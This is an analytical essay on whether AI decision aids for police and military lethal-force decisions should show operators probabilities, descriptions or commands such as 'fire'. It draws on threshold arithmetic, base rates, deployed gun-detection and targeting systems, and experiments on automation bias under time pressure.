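# Directive language in AI decision aids for split-second lethal-force decisions

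## The systems, their users and the forms their output can take

A decision aid is a system that informs or advises a person making a decision. In decisions about whether to use lethal force, that person (the operator) may be a police officer, a soldier or a member of a weapon crew. The aid itself does not fire. Armies have had such aids for decades. In January 1984, the US Army fielded Patriot, a missile system whose computers help a crew classify and attack aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples to recognise things in images and other data, has since brought decision aids to school cameras, rifle sights and soldiers' headsets.

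A decision aid can describe what its sensors pick up, attach a probability to it, or name an action for the operator to take. Output is directive if it names an action and descriptive if it only makes a statement about the world. People disagree about which kind an operator with seconds to decide should get.

### One score, five outputs

In a hypothetical scene, a man standing a few metres from a police officer pulls a dark object from his jacket pocket. A camera feeds the image to a model, which scores the object as a firearm at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest of the example changes only the words that reach the officer, which can take five forms, from the least directive to the most.

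1. *Probability: "handgun, 70%."* The officer learns how strong the evidence is and, if the score is trustworthy, that in three such cases out of ten the object is something else. The output leaves out where to look and what the man is doing with the thing. It also needs interpreting, because no number settles by itself whether to shoot.
2. *Plain description: "possible handgun, right hand."* Now the officer has a place to look and can check. The number has gone, though. A designer could attach the same words to a score of 0.55 and a score of 0.95, and the officer would have no way to tell them apart.
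3. *Threat level: "threat: high", or a red light.* This adds a judgement of how serious the situation is, and a person can take it in at a glance. What the judgement rests on is missing. A probable gun pointed at the ground and a possible gun coming up towards the officer might both show red, and somebody had to choose the score at which amber turns into red.
4. *Recommendation: "recommend engage."* ("Engage" is the military word for attacking a target.) The officer gets an answer to the question actually at hand, and the phrasing still marks it as advice. To produce it, a designer had to decide how many wrongful shootings to accept for each officer saved. None of that weighing appears in the two words, and neither does the 30% chance that the object is harmless.
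5. *Command: "fire."* One syllable, nothing to interpret. The evidence is gone, and so is any sign that this is advice, or that the officer could also shout, step behind the car or wait another half second.

Steps 1 to 3 are descriptive and steps 4 and 5 are directive, with the threat level as a borderline case. "Threat: high" names no action, but an officer trained to draw a weapon on seeing red will treat the colour as an order. With each step, the designer makes more of the decision in advance, without seeing the man the officer faces.

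One screen can also combine these forms. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a post by ARI, a US AI policy advocacy group, opens with an invented naval scene in which an officer's console shows a 94 percent confidence score and a recommendation to engage. She authorises the strike after reading the score, without time to ask what accounts for the other six percent.

Any of the five outputs can be wrong in two ways. If the man is holding a phone, every one of them is a false alarm, a report of a threat that is not there (even "70%", if the designer treats that score as enough to raise an alert). If he is holding a gun and the officer gets no output because the designer suppressed every score below 0.80, that is a miss, a failure to report a threat that is there. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. The form of the output does not change this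 trade-off, but it changes what the officer would do by following a mistaken output. Following "possible handgun, right hand" would mean looking at a phone, while following "fire" would mean shooting the man holding it.

### What is in use, and who reads it

Camera gun detection runs on ordinary surveillance video. Omnilert, a Virginia company, says its software is deployed in more than 600 US schools. The software searches the footage for objects that resemble firearms and estimates the likelihood of a threat (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Alerts above a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff and then to school security, with video, enlarged images of the suspected weapon and the alert's status. At a competitor, ZeroEyes, an analyst sees a green box around the suspected gun and either presses "dispatch" or marks a false positive. The dispatched alert contains the boxed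 image, the camera's location and the time, according to ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions*. This alert is at step 2 on the scale above, in picture form.

The first person to read a camera alert is usually at a desk, and an armed officer sees it late, if at all. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) assigns the district's own safety staff to validate or cancel alerts, while other administrators receive them for awareness only. The Baltimore Banner reported that the alert in the 2025 Kenwood High School false alarm went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. Matthews cites a state inspector general's finding that Omnilert's human monitoring removed 96 percent of the objects its software had flagged in the county. ZeroEyes tunes its software to prioritize catching guns and relies on its analysts to screen out false alarms,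 and another company page advertises that human review "ensures zero false positives". The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems and found four using AI on camera feeds. It states that no system it discusses identifies weapons with 100% accuracy and that every alert needs a human check.

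Dispatch tools pass alerts to the people who respond. ZeroEyes, for example, sends its verified detections to first responders through RapidSOS, an emergency data service. The alert is read by a dispatcher or an officer in a car. An officer who gets the news by radio hears the dispatcher's sentence and never sees the picture. Threat-score tools rate a person or an address, whereas camera systems rate an object. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows how such a score works in a military setting. The story is fiction, though Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, maintains that advanced militaries already use the technology in it. Software scores each resident of a town from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of belonging to the enemy army, and classifies everyone at seven or above as a member. The cut-off therefore turns a graded estimate into a category before an analyst sees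 the case and has to confirm or reject the rating.

Sights and headsets show the output to the person holding the weapon. Schogol (2026) reports in *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* that the US Army is buying a rifle-mounted sight, the SMASH 2000LE, under a $10.7 million contract, mainly to shoot down small drones. In this family of sights, the shooter sees a box around the target and locks on with a switch. The weapon then fires only when its aim is good enough to hit, according to the defence publisher Janes. This stretches the definition of a decision aid, since the soldier chooses the target but the sight controls when the weapon fires. Headsets mainly change what the soldier sees. Nieberg (2026), in *The battery for this next-gen headset is built into the ballistic plate*, describes Anduril's EagleEye, which overlays compass markers, messages from command,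 tags on people and places, and battlefield alerts. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, has promised soldiers "an AI partner embedded in your display" (Overt Defense, *AUSA 2025*, 2025). The demonstrations show tags and alerts, though a partner might do more.

Three soldiers normally staff the control station of a Patriot air-defence system. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their roles: a tactical control officer typically makes the decision to fire, an assistant can press the "engage" switch, and a third soldier handles communications. The radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew adds outside information and the rules of engagement. Hawley describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only after a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires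 unless a person stops it. In automatic mode, the system is no longer a decision aid.

Target-nominating software serves staff officers and analysts, who are often far from the fighting. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which every US combatant command uses, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Its models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video and display each one inside a yellow box. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, says a user can then select a target and compare the available weapons by measures such as time to strike. Al-Monitor (2026) adds that the software helps determine the best course of action for a strike. Rozouvan, who drew on conversations in May 2026 with Maven's maker, Palantir, writes in *Special Report* that the company can automate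 parts of the process until the person only has to approve a target, after which the software links sensor to weapon. In trials a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

These products therefore mostly show a person boxes, labels or pictures. Advice about action appears mainly in targeting software, where the public accounts concern how to strike more than whether to. The two plainest recommendations to attack in these sources, in the Airwars story and ARI's naval scene, are fictional. None of the products above, as makers and reporters describe them, orders a person to shoot, but armies classify much of what their consoles display, so this covers only what is public. Patriot's modes either require a person to authorise the shot or let the machine fire by itself, and no mode has the machine order a person to fire.

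### Three time scales

How much the wording matters depends on how long the operator has, and these systems run on very different clocks.

A close-range shooting can be over in under two seconds when a hand is already moving. Camera detection is too slow to help in that time, because ZeroEyes gives three to five seconds as its fastest time to send an alert, and the officer must then travel to the scene. A camera alert can still shape, several minutes beforehand, what the officer expects to see on arrival. Only a device the officer or soldier is already wearing or looking through could deliver a word within the two seconds.

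Air defence crews have tens of seconds to act. The commander of the destroyer USS Carney, which faced anti-ship ballistic missiles in the Red Sea, put the whole sequence at "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time, which they could not extend, the crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's own weapons, and make sure nobody was standing on deck.

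Planned strikes take minutes to hours, and the time pressure has a different source. The analyst in the Airwars story has three minutes to review the evidence on a man who scored seven, and skips part of it for lack of time. The army has judged the threat imminent, but no missile is in the air, and the army's own procedure sets the three-minute limit. Events can also impose a real deadline on a planned strike, as when a convoy is about to leave the site later in the same story. But an organisation that wants its analysts to have ten minutes can very often give them ten. ARI similarly distinguishes engagement windows set by physics from those set by doctrine. "Split-second" fairly describes the close-range shooting and, loosely, air defence. Applied to a planned strike, the term makes a chosen tempo look unavoidable, and any argument for commands that rests on the shortage of time loses most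 of its force.

### The case for commands and the case for descriptions

People who favour commands argue that the officer has too little time to interpret information. An officer who reads "handgun, 70%" still has to decide what to do, and may not have time to do so in under two seconds. The command "Fire" removes that step. A designer can also weigh false alarms against misses beforehand, with test data and legal advice, while the officer would have to do it frightened. The best precedent is air defence. Hawley is wary of automation and argued for years against using Patriot's automatic mode on ordinary aircraft, but even he accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for direct human participation. However, this supports letting the machine act, and gives no obvious reason to keep a person whose only job is to carry out its commands.

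One argument for descriptions is that the person who pulls the trigger will answer for it, perhaps in court, and so should be the one who judges. Another is that the system can lack context the person has. The score of 0.70 concerns an object in an image and does not reflect the fact that the officer has just asked the man for his driving licence. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they perform badly in unusual or ambiguous situations, and he assigns those situations to the human operators, "if they have the time and expertise".

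That condition is the weak point of the case. ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack it authorises, with exemptions for systems that intercept incoming munitions and waivers for commanders. It relies largely on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Those drivers needed at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and that picture kept improving up to about seven seconds. ARI calls this a close civilian analogue and notes that research on the subject itself is limited. The match is looser than that, because a driver does not have to judge whether a stranger is armed. If the figure carries over even roughly, though, an officer who has a second and a half to use a description makes the judgement in name only. Much then depends on whether a person with that little time corrects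 any of the machine's errors or only passes them on, which experiments can measure.

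## What is lost between a probability and an order

To correct a machine's error, an operator has to weigh its evidence against other evidence. An officer can do this with "Handgun, 70%" but not with "Fire", which results from comparing a probability with a cut-off and omits both numbers.

### The threshold behind "fire"

Suppose that the officer in the earlier scene can only shoot or hold fire, and that the man either is a deadly threat or is not. Call the probability that he is a threat p. L_false is the loss from wrongly shooting him, and L_miss is the loss from wrongly holding fire. Shooting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L_miss. Shooting has the lower expected loss when

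(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss,

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two classes, such as approving or refusing a card payment. The rule assumes a calibrated model, meaning that 70% of the objects with a score of 0.70 are guns.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two losses. A designer who counts a wrongful killing as being as bad as a wrongful failure to shoot gets a threshold of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and one who counts it as nine times as bad gets 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the aid uses the score of 0.70 as p, the same image produces "fire" under equal weights and "hold fire" under nine to one. The calculation also works in reverse, because at the threshold the odds p / (1 − p) equal L_false / L_miss. A probability of 0.70 means odds of 2.33 to 1, so whoever built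 an aid that outputs "fire" at 0.70 has, knowingly or not, counted a wrongful killing as at most 2.33 times as bad as a wrongful failure to shoot.

A team can easily decide how to weigh errors without realising it. Standard learning algorithms maximise accuracy, which Elkan points out amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that accuracy treats every error as equally serious; in criminal sentencing, it would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. A team that tunes a gun detector for accuracy and then attaches the word "fire" to its positive results has given false alarms and missed guns equal weight, perhaps without discussing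 it.

The simple formula also assigns no loss to a justified shooting, although somebody dies. Elkan's general version allows a loss for correct decisions too. If each kind of mistake has a loss of 1 and a justified shooting has a loss of 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The losses also change from scene to scene. A crowd behind the man raises L_false, and a hostage beside him raises L_miss. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) covers this by giving each case its own threshold, but an aid can only do that if it detects the crowd.

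### Who sets the weights

In the public examples, the person who acts on the output seldom sets the threshold for an alert. In October 2022, a scanner made by Evolv, a US security company, reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity and got a 50% false alarm rate, according to a complaint by the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator. The officials had in effect given more weight to missed weapons relative to false alarms, and the guards at the door had to handle the resulting alarms.

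The makers of decision aids have their own interests, which can affect how they word advice. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that knows the score, shares liability for mistakes with the human decision maker, and words its advice partly to influence when that person commits resources to a closer review. The advice that serves this provider best can be the same for cases on opposite sides of the cut-off for immediate action.

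For military strikes, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, supposes that the Israeli army has a threshold of this sort and says that human involvement arguably matters most in setting it. That seems right as a moral claim, but it also means that the person whose judgement matters most may have finished work months before the strike. Even if an army printed the ratio in the manual, an operator who later saw "recommend engage" would not know whether the case had cleared the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin.

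### Rare guns and false alerts

A score that is right in one place can be badly wrong in another. Suppose a camera system examines 10,000 cases, one of which involves a real gun. The system detects 99% of guns and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. On average, it will produce 0.99 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999). So only about 1% of its alerts are true, even though most buyers would call the detector excellent.

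Such an alert still gives someone good reason to look at the picture, because it raises the probability of a gun a hundredfold, to 1%. But 1% is far below 50%, let alone 90%, and an aid that turned each alert into "fire" would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

Baltimore County's record looks much like the invented example. Its schools have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and The Baltimore Banner reports that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. A gunshot detector in San Jose, California, did far better. It produced 123 alerts in four months, of which the city confirmed 50% as gunfire and 34% as false, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024). The comparison is loose because the sensors differ, but part of the gap is presumably that gunfire makes up a larger share of loud bangs in those neighbourhoods than guns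 do of the things pupils hold.

The meaning of a probability also depends on the base rate. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, which in odds form multiplies the model's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose half the images a model was trained on showed guns, and a score of 0.70 was correct for those images. In a school where one case in 10,000 involves a gun, the same score means a chance of about 1 in 4,300. At emergency calls where one person in five has a gun, it means 37%. These figures assume that guns and harmless objects look the same in the training images and in both settings, which may not be true. The officer knows whether this is a school or an armed robbery, but a command gives the officer no probability to adjust for the setting. In practice, no one will do this conversion in two seconds even with the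 number on the display, so the designer should do it beforehand.

### What the officer could have added

Other evidence takes less arithmetic. If 0.70 is correct for this setting, the odds that the man's dark object is a gun are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. The officer now sees the object lying on the man's open palm. If this sight is ten times more likely when the object is not a gun, the odds fall to 0.23, and the probability falls to 0.23 / 1.23, or about 0.19. Under both thresholds above, the better choice is now to hold fire.

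With "fire", the officer cannot do this. The officer learns only that the score was above some cut-off, and the command is the same whether the score was 0.70 or 0.99. At 0.70, a glimpse of the open hand should stop the officer from firing. At 0.99, the same glimpse lowers the odds from 99 to 9.9, which still leaves a probability of 0.91, so on the arithmetic alone it should not stop the officer.

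Replacing a probability with an order always loses information, because anyone who has the probability and the threshold can work out the order, but nobody can recover the probability from the order. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) uses a standard statistical definition, under which one calibrated predictor is more informative than another if it serves a decision maker at least as well in every decision problem. By that definition, the probability is more informative than any command derived from it.

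The definition assumes a decision maker who uses information perfectly, and people do not. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) argues that replacing a fine-grained score with a few well-chosen categories can improve the decisions of biased humans. *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024) reports such an improvement among loan underwriters, though the trial's registry entry lists it as still in development. Some clinicians also want plainer advice. One clinician interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical events, responded to the label "medium risk" by asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time when the AI recommended one and 42.9% when it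 listed options to avoid, but neither group differed significantly from physicians without AI.

All of this counts against assuming that more information always helps, and it makes the choice of display a serious problem in its own right. It is not quite an argument for displaying "fire", because "gun likely" and "gun unlikely" are also coarse but name no action.

A bare category also leaves the person to guess how strong the evidence is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 Americans estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their estimates. They moved most when the recommendation contradicted something they had been nearly sure of. Evidence of a fixed strength should move people less when they are nearly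 sure than when they are undecided. At odds of 2.33 to 1, it moves a person from 50% to 70%, but from 5% only to 11%. The pattern appeared even among participants who knew how accurate the AI was. An online task about faces is very different from an armed encounter, but if the result carries over, the word "gun" alone would move an officer most when that officer was almost certain of seeing a phone.

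### When both have seen the same thing

Multiplying odds is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, given the truth about the gun, and often they will not be. For example, the model's 0.70 may come from a dark, angular shape that the officer also sees and privately judges 70% likely to be a gun. Starting from even odds, an officer who treats the two judgments as independent gets 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, a probability of 0.84. If both judgments rest only on the shape, the correct probability is still 0.70. When a wrongful killing is weighted four times as heavily as a wrongful failure to shoot, the threshold for shooting is 0.8, so counting the shape twice would lead the officer to shoot when the correct probability would not.

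An officer can also underestimate the threat. If the camera had a clear view of the open hand, the score of 0.70 already accounts for it. An officer who divides the odds by ten again gets 0.19 instead of the correct 0.70, and that mistake could get the officer killed.

Economists call this double counting correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that an informative AI signal can make such a person's decisions worse. In a follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) find that when the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make the person and the AI less accurate together, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice. They also estimated how people weigh AI advice, using data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's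 help. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the workers gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. They could not determine from these data how well the workers allowed for overlap.

So an ideal officer given a number could make the adjustment from 0.70 to 0.19, but real officers will do it roughly at best. An aid helps most if it supplies what the officer lacks, such as a view from another angle. But officers can allow for overlap between the machine's evidence and their own only if they know what the machine saw.

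### What the score leaves out

The examples so far have used the probability of a gun as the probability of a deadly threat. Even the presence of a gun is often inferred from something else. Evolv's scanners respond only to metal, according to an FTC complaint quoted by EFF, a US digital rights group. In the Kenwood High School false alarm, The Baltimore Banner reports, a state inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand.

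The formula needs the probability that the man has a gun, is about to shoot, and can be stopped only by lethal force. Suppose the chance of a gun is 0.70, the chance that an armed man in this situation is about to shoot is 0.40, and the chance that only lethal force would stop him is 0.50. The probability is then 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.14. These figures are invented, but the three probabilities must be multiplied whatever their values. Even if the man certainly has a gun, the result is only 0.20. For example, he may be an off-duty officer, or he may be putting the gun down because someone told him to.

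Intent is not directly visible in an image. A designer could train a model to recognise raised hands or a rising barrel, which would help, but the model would be scoring postures, and someone would still have to infer whether the person is surrendering or attacking. The legal tests for force depend on that same question.

The formula compares only two actions, so adding an alternative to force changes it. Suppose each of the two mistakes has a loss of 1, and a third action, stepping behind the car and shouting, has a loss of 0.1 whether or not the threat is real. The fixed 0.1 is a simplification, since cover is riskier when the threat is real. Shooting is then better than taking cover only when 1 − p is below 0.1, so the threshold for shooting rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the two mistakes still have equal losses. To issue "fire" responsibly, an aid would therefore need information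 about available cover, such as the car.

### Whose decision it is

The philosopher Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that a decision belongs to the person who formally takes it when it reflects that person's value judgements. He separates this from accountability, which concerns whom to blame. An "attributability gap" arises when someone uses a tool that presupposes values, those values significantly influence the outcome, and the user has not endorsed them. His example is a recruiter who follows an algorithm's ranking of candidates without understanding which qualities decided it. The gap remains even if the algorithm happens to share the recruiter's values, because the recruiter had no insight into the algorithm's values.

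Zeiser argues that recommendations are the clearest case because they presuppose an aim, a suitable means, and a way of weighing drawbacks and side effects. The threshold formula supports his argument in the case of "fire". Under the formula, an officer who thinks a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a wrongful failure to shoot should fire only above 0.90. An officer with that belief who obeys a "fire" issued at 0.70 has acted against it, even if every fact in the model was correct.

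Law, policy and rules of engagement, rather than private values, are supposed to govern when police officers and soldiers kill, and few people would want their chance of being shot to depend on which officer turned up. This is a strong objection to Zeiser's proposal to let users adjust the tool to their own values, but it leaves room for another of Zeiser's remedies, letting users understand and endorse the values already in it. A police force could publish its ratio, debate it in public and train officers on it. That would narrow the gap for directive output but not close it, because an officer who endorsed the general rule still could not tell whether it applied to a particular man. Refusing a recommendation also carries risks for the user. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation that stayed on record.

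Zeiser's remaining remedy is a descriptive system, but he warns that it would still reflect values, since developers decide what to detect, how to define it and which data to collect. He cites research in which commercial gender classifiers made more errors on darker faces. A gun detector could also make more errors on some groups than others, even if it does not consider race. The inspector general concluded that the Kenwood software showed no bias. According to The Baltimore Banner, the reason was that the software considers only a moving object and not race or gender, but that does not establish that it errs equally often on everyone.

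The warning applies most strongly when the category is social. Fortune (2024), relaying an investigation based on Israeli intelligence sources, described Lavender, a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched the characteristics of known militants. Its training data included some civil defence workers. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes a method in which a human specifies the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine then finds people who fit. A high score is descriptive in form because it names no action, but it depends on someone's earlier decision about who resembles a combatant, and that decision can determine who dies.

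Zeiser is right about both forms, but the operator's chance of catching the problem differs. An officer who reads "possible handgun, right hand" can look at the hand, while an analyst who reads a membership score can't check it by looking, because membership isn't visible. RUSI recommends corroborating a machine's identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals. But Lavender reportedly learned from phone data, so an analyst who took that advice could be counting the same evidence twice.

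## How time pressure changes the use of advice

For choices that take about a second, psychologists often assume that people gather evidence until they have enough to act, rather than calculating odds. The most widely used version is the drift diffusion model, which dates from 1978. It separates what a person expects from what the person sees, so it can help show where advice enters a decision and how a deadline affects it.

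### The drift diffusion model

An officer's decision is like a marker moving along a scale from "don't shoot" at the bottom to "shoot" at the top. The starting point is the marker's position before a man comes into view. At 0.5, halfway up, the officer leans neither way, while at 0.7 the officer already leans towards shooting. Once the man is visible, each glimpse moves the marker, and the drift rate is its average speed and direction. A clear view of a gun produces a fast upward drift, a blurred gun a slower one, and a phone a downward drift. Because glimpses are noisy, the marker moves erratically and sometimes reaches the top even though the man is holding a phone.

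The distance from bottom to top is the threshold, which represents how much evidence the officer requires. The officer has decided when the marker reaches either end. Non-decision time covers everything else, mainly registering the image and moving the finger, and lengthens the response without affecting the choice.

This is closely related to multiplying odds, because multiplying numbers amounts to adding their logarithms. The starting point plays the part of the odds before the officer looks. If a is the threshold, b the starting point as a fraction of a, and v the drift rate, with the noise set to 1, the chance of ending at "shoot" is

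P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2vab)) / (1 − e^(−2va)).

People with less time decide on less evidence. Pleskac and colleagues showed this in 2017 by allowing participants more time in a shooting task, which raised their thresholds, meaning the amount of evidence they needed before deciding. People with a low threshold decide after a few glimpses, so they have little chance to correct an initial lean toward the wrong choice.

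Advice could move the starting point, or it could change the drift by altering how the officer interprets each glimpse. The table applies the formula to a case where a man is holding a phone and the officer has received a false message that the man has a gun. The parameter values are invented.

| Effect of the false message | Chance of shooting, high threshold (a = 3) | Chance of shooting, low threshold (a = 1) |
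|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0.5, v = −1) | 5% | 27% |
| Starting point rises to 0.7 | 16% | 48% |
| Drift weakens to −0.5 | 18% | 38% |
| Drift reverses to +0.25 | 68% | 56% |

Shifting the starting point raises the error rate by 11 percentage points for an officer with time and by 21 for an officer in a hurry. Weakening the drift raises it by roughly the same amount for both. If the message is so persuasive that the phone starts to look like a gun, extra time makes the error more likely. So whether a few more seconds would protect people from bad advice depends partly on which parameter the advice changes.

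### What the word "armed" changes

In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) estimated these parameters for students and sworn US police officers. Participants did the first-person shooter task, a standard laboratory exercise. They see a photograph of a man holding a handgun or a harmless object such as a wallet, and have 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot".

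A few seconds before each photograph, participants read a message imitating what a police dispatcher might pass on. It described the man in the photograph but did not tell participants what to do. It always gave his race correctly. Half the messages added that he was armed, which was true in 75% of those cases. When the message did not mention a weapon, 25% of the men were armed. Participants knew that the weapon information could be wrong, but not how often.

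Messages about weapons had a large effect on shooting errors in one study of 118 students and 100 officers. Officers who received messages wrongly shot 13.3% of unarmed men when the message did not mention a weapon and 21.7% when it falsely did. For students, the figures were 18.5% and 29.2%. True weapon messages reduced the opposite error. Officers failed to shoot 14.5% of armed men after a true weapon message, compared with 25.0% when the message gave only race. Paul Taylor's later dispatch experiment, which used a more realistic police simulator, had broadly consistent results.

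The messages mainly changed the drift. A true weapon message strengthened the drift towards shooting by 0.93, and a false one weakened the drift towards holding fire by 0.77. Both effects are large, at around one standard deviation. The starting point instead moved towards not shooting, by 0.044 for students and 0.074 for officers. An earlier study with 102 students and 51 officers had found the same odd pattern.

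Johnson and colleagues suspect that participants overcorrected. Several said they had tried to ignore the weapon information. They may have held back their expectation without noticing that they were now looking for a gun instead of asking what the object was. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, warning operators that an aid makes mistakes could make them feel more cautious without changing how they see the object.

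A separate experiment, with 102 students and no messages, tested whether the starting point measures a leaning. It varied the points that participants won and lost across two rounds. By the threshold formula for losses, the rewards in one round favoured shooting whenever the probability of a gun exceeded 0.17, and in the other only when it exceeded 0.83. As expected, the starting point was higher when the rewards favoured shooting (0.535) than when they did not (0.497). But the drift changed too, and participants shot 38.7% of unarmed men when the rewards favoured shooting, compared with 20.6% when they did not. The weights therefore seem to affect how the operator reads the scene, which is a problem for any plan in which a designer supplies the weights and the operator supplies a neutral reading.

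Officers were better than students at telling guns from harmless objects, and they required more evidence before deciding, which may have hidden a racial bias. Without any message, officers' starting points were 0.03 closer to "shoot" for Black men than for white men, yet their errors did not differ significantly by the man's race. In a simulation based on their data, the effect of this bias on decisions shrank to zero as the required evidence increased. Johnson and colleagues expect a stronger bias to show in decisions under greater time pressure. In the experiments, accurately telling participants the man's race beforehand removed the measured racial bias in both groups.

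All this comes from people pressing buttons, with no option to take cover or shout.

### When the advice comes from a machine

Applying these results to an AI that advises an armed officer is an inference, though research on calmer tasks gives it some support. The psychologist Luke Strickland and colleagues modelled people deciding whether two aircraft were on course to come too close. In their model, each answer has its own running total of evidence. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* explains that automated advice can make the total for the answer it favours grow faster or the total for the other grow more slowly.

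Strickland's team found in *Automated decision aids* (2023) that participants with an aid were more accurate than those without one when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. They mostly treated an unreliable aid as an adviser, but added a reliable aid's output directly to their own evidence. Participants who trusted the aid more gave its output more weight as evidence. A very accurate gun detector might therefore influence an officer much as a glimpse of a gun does, even on the rare occasions when the detector is wrong.

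*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) hypothesizes a different mechanism, in which people used to fluent AI output start out close to accepting whatever the AI suggests. The weapon messages instead moved the starting point away from accepting the advice. But participants knew the messages could be wrong, so an AI they trusted might have a different effect.

Advice can also raise the threshold. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked 46 people to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a broken bone. Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond when the advice was labeled "AI" than when it supposedly came from other participants. In the model, a higher threshold accounted for the delay, with no difference in how fast evidence accumulated. The extra caution did not make people agree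 with the AI less often.

### Experiments with deadlines

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a reason. It named the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers on the screen. Some saw the advice at once, some had to answer before seeing it, and some had no AI.

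| Condition | Accuracy: no timer / timer | Seconds per puzzle: no timer / timer | Followed wrong or second-best advice: no timer / timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

Time pressure made the advice more valuable and more dangerous. Accuracy fell sharply among people working alone and hardly at all among people with an AI. But those who saw the advice first also followed many more of its bad recommendations. (Psychologists call the habit of following an aid in place of checking other evidence automation bias.)

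A first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, found no significant increase of this kind. That may be because people who had worked against the clock kept their hurried habits in later untimed blocks. This suggests that an operator's behaviour in a calm moment can depend on earlier time pressure.

These puzzles took 40 seconds or more, closer to the pace of an air defence crew than to that of a police officer facing a drawn gun. Results from studies with shorter deadlines are less consistent. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two such studies. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage, and the shorter limit hurt performance with or without an aid. Tatasciore and Loft had people use automated advice to choose uncrewed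 vehicles for missions, and participants caught fewer errors in the advice with 12 seconds than with 25.

Salatino's own experiment comes closest to a lethal decision. Thirty-six cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of moral dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest effect, and they do not say how often the AI was wrong, so the experiment does not establish whether hurried soldiers follow bad advice.

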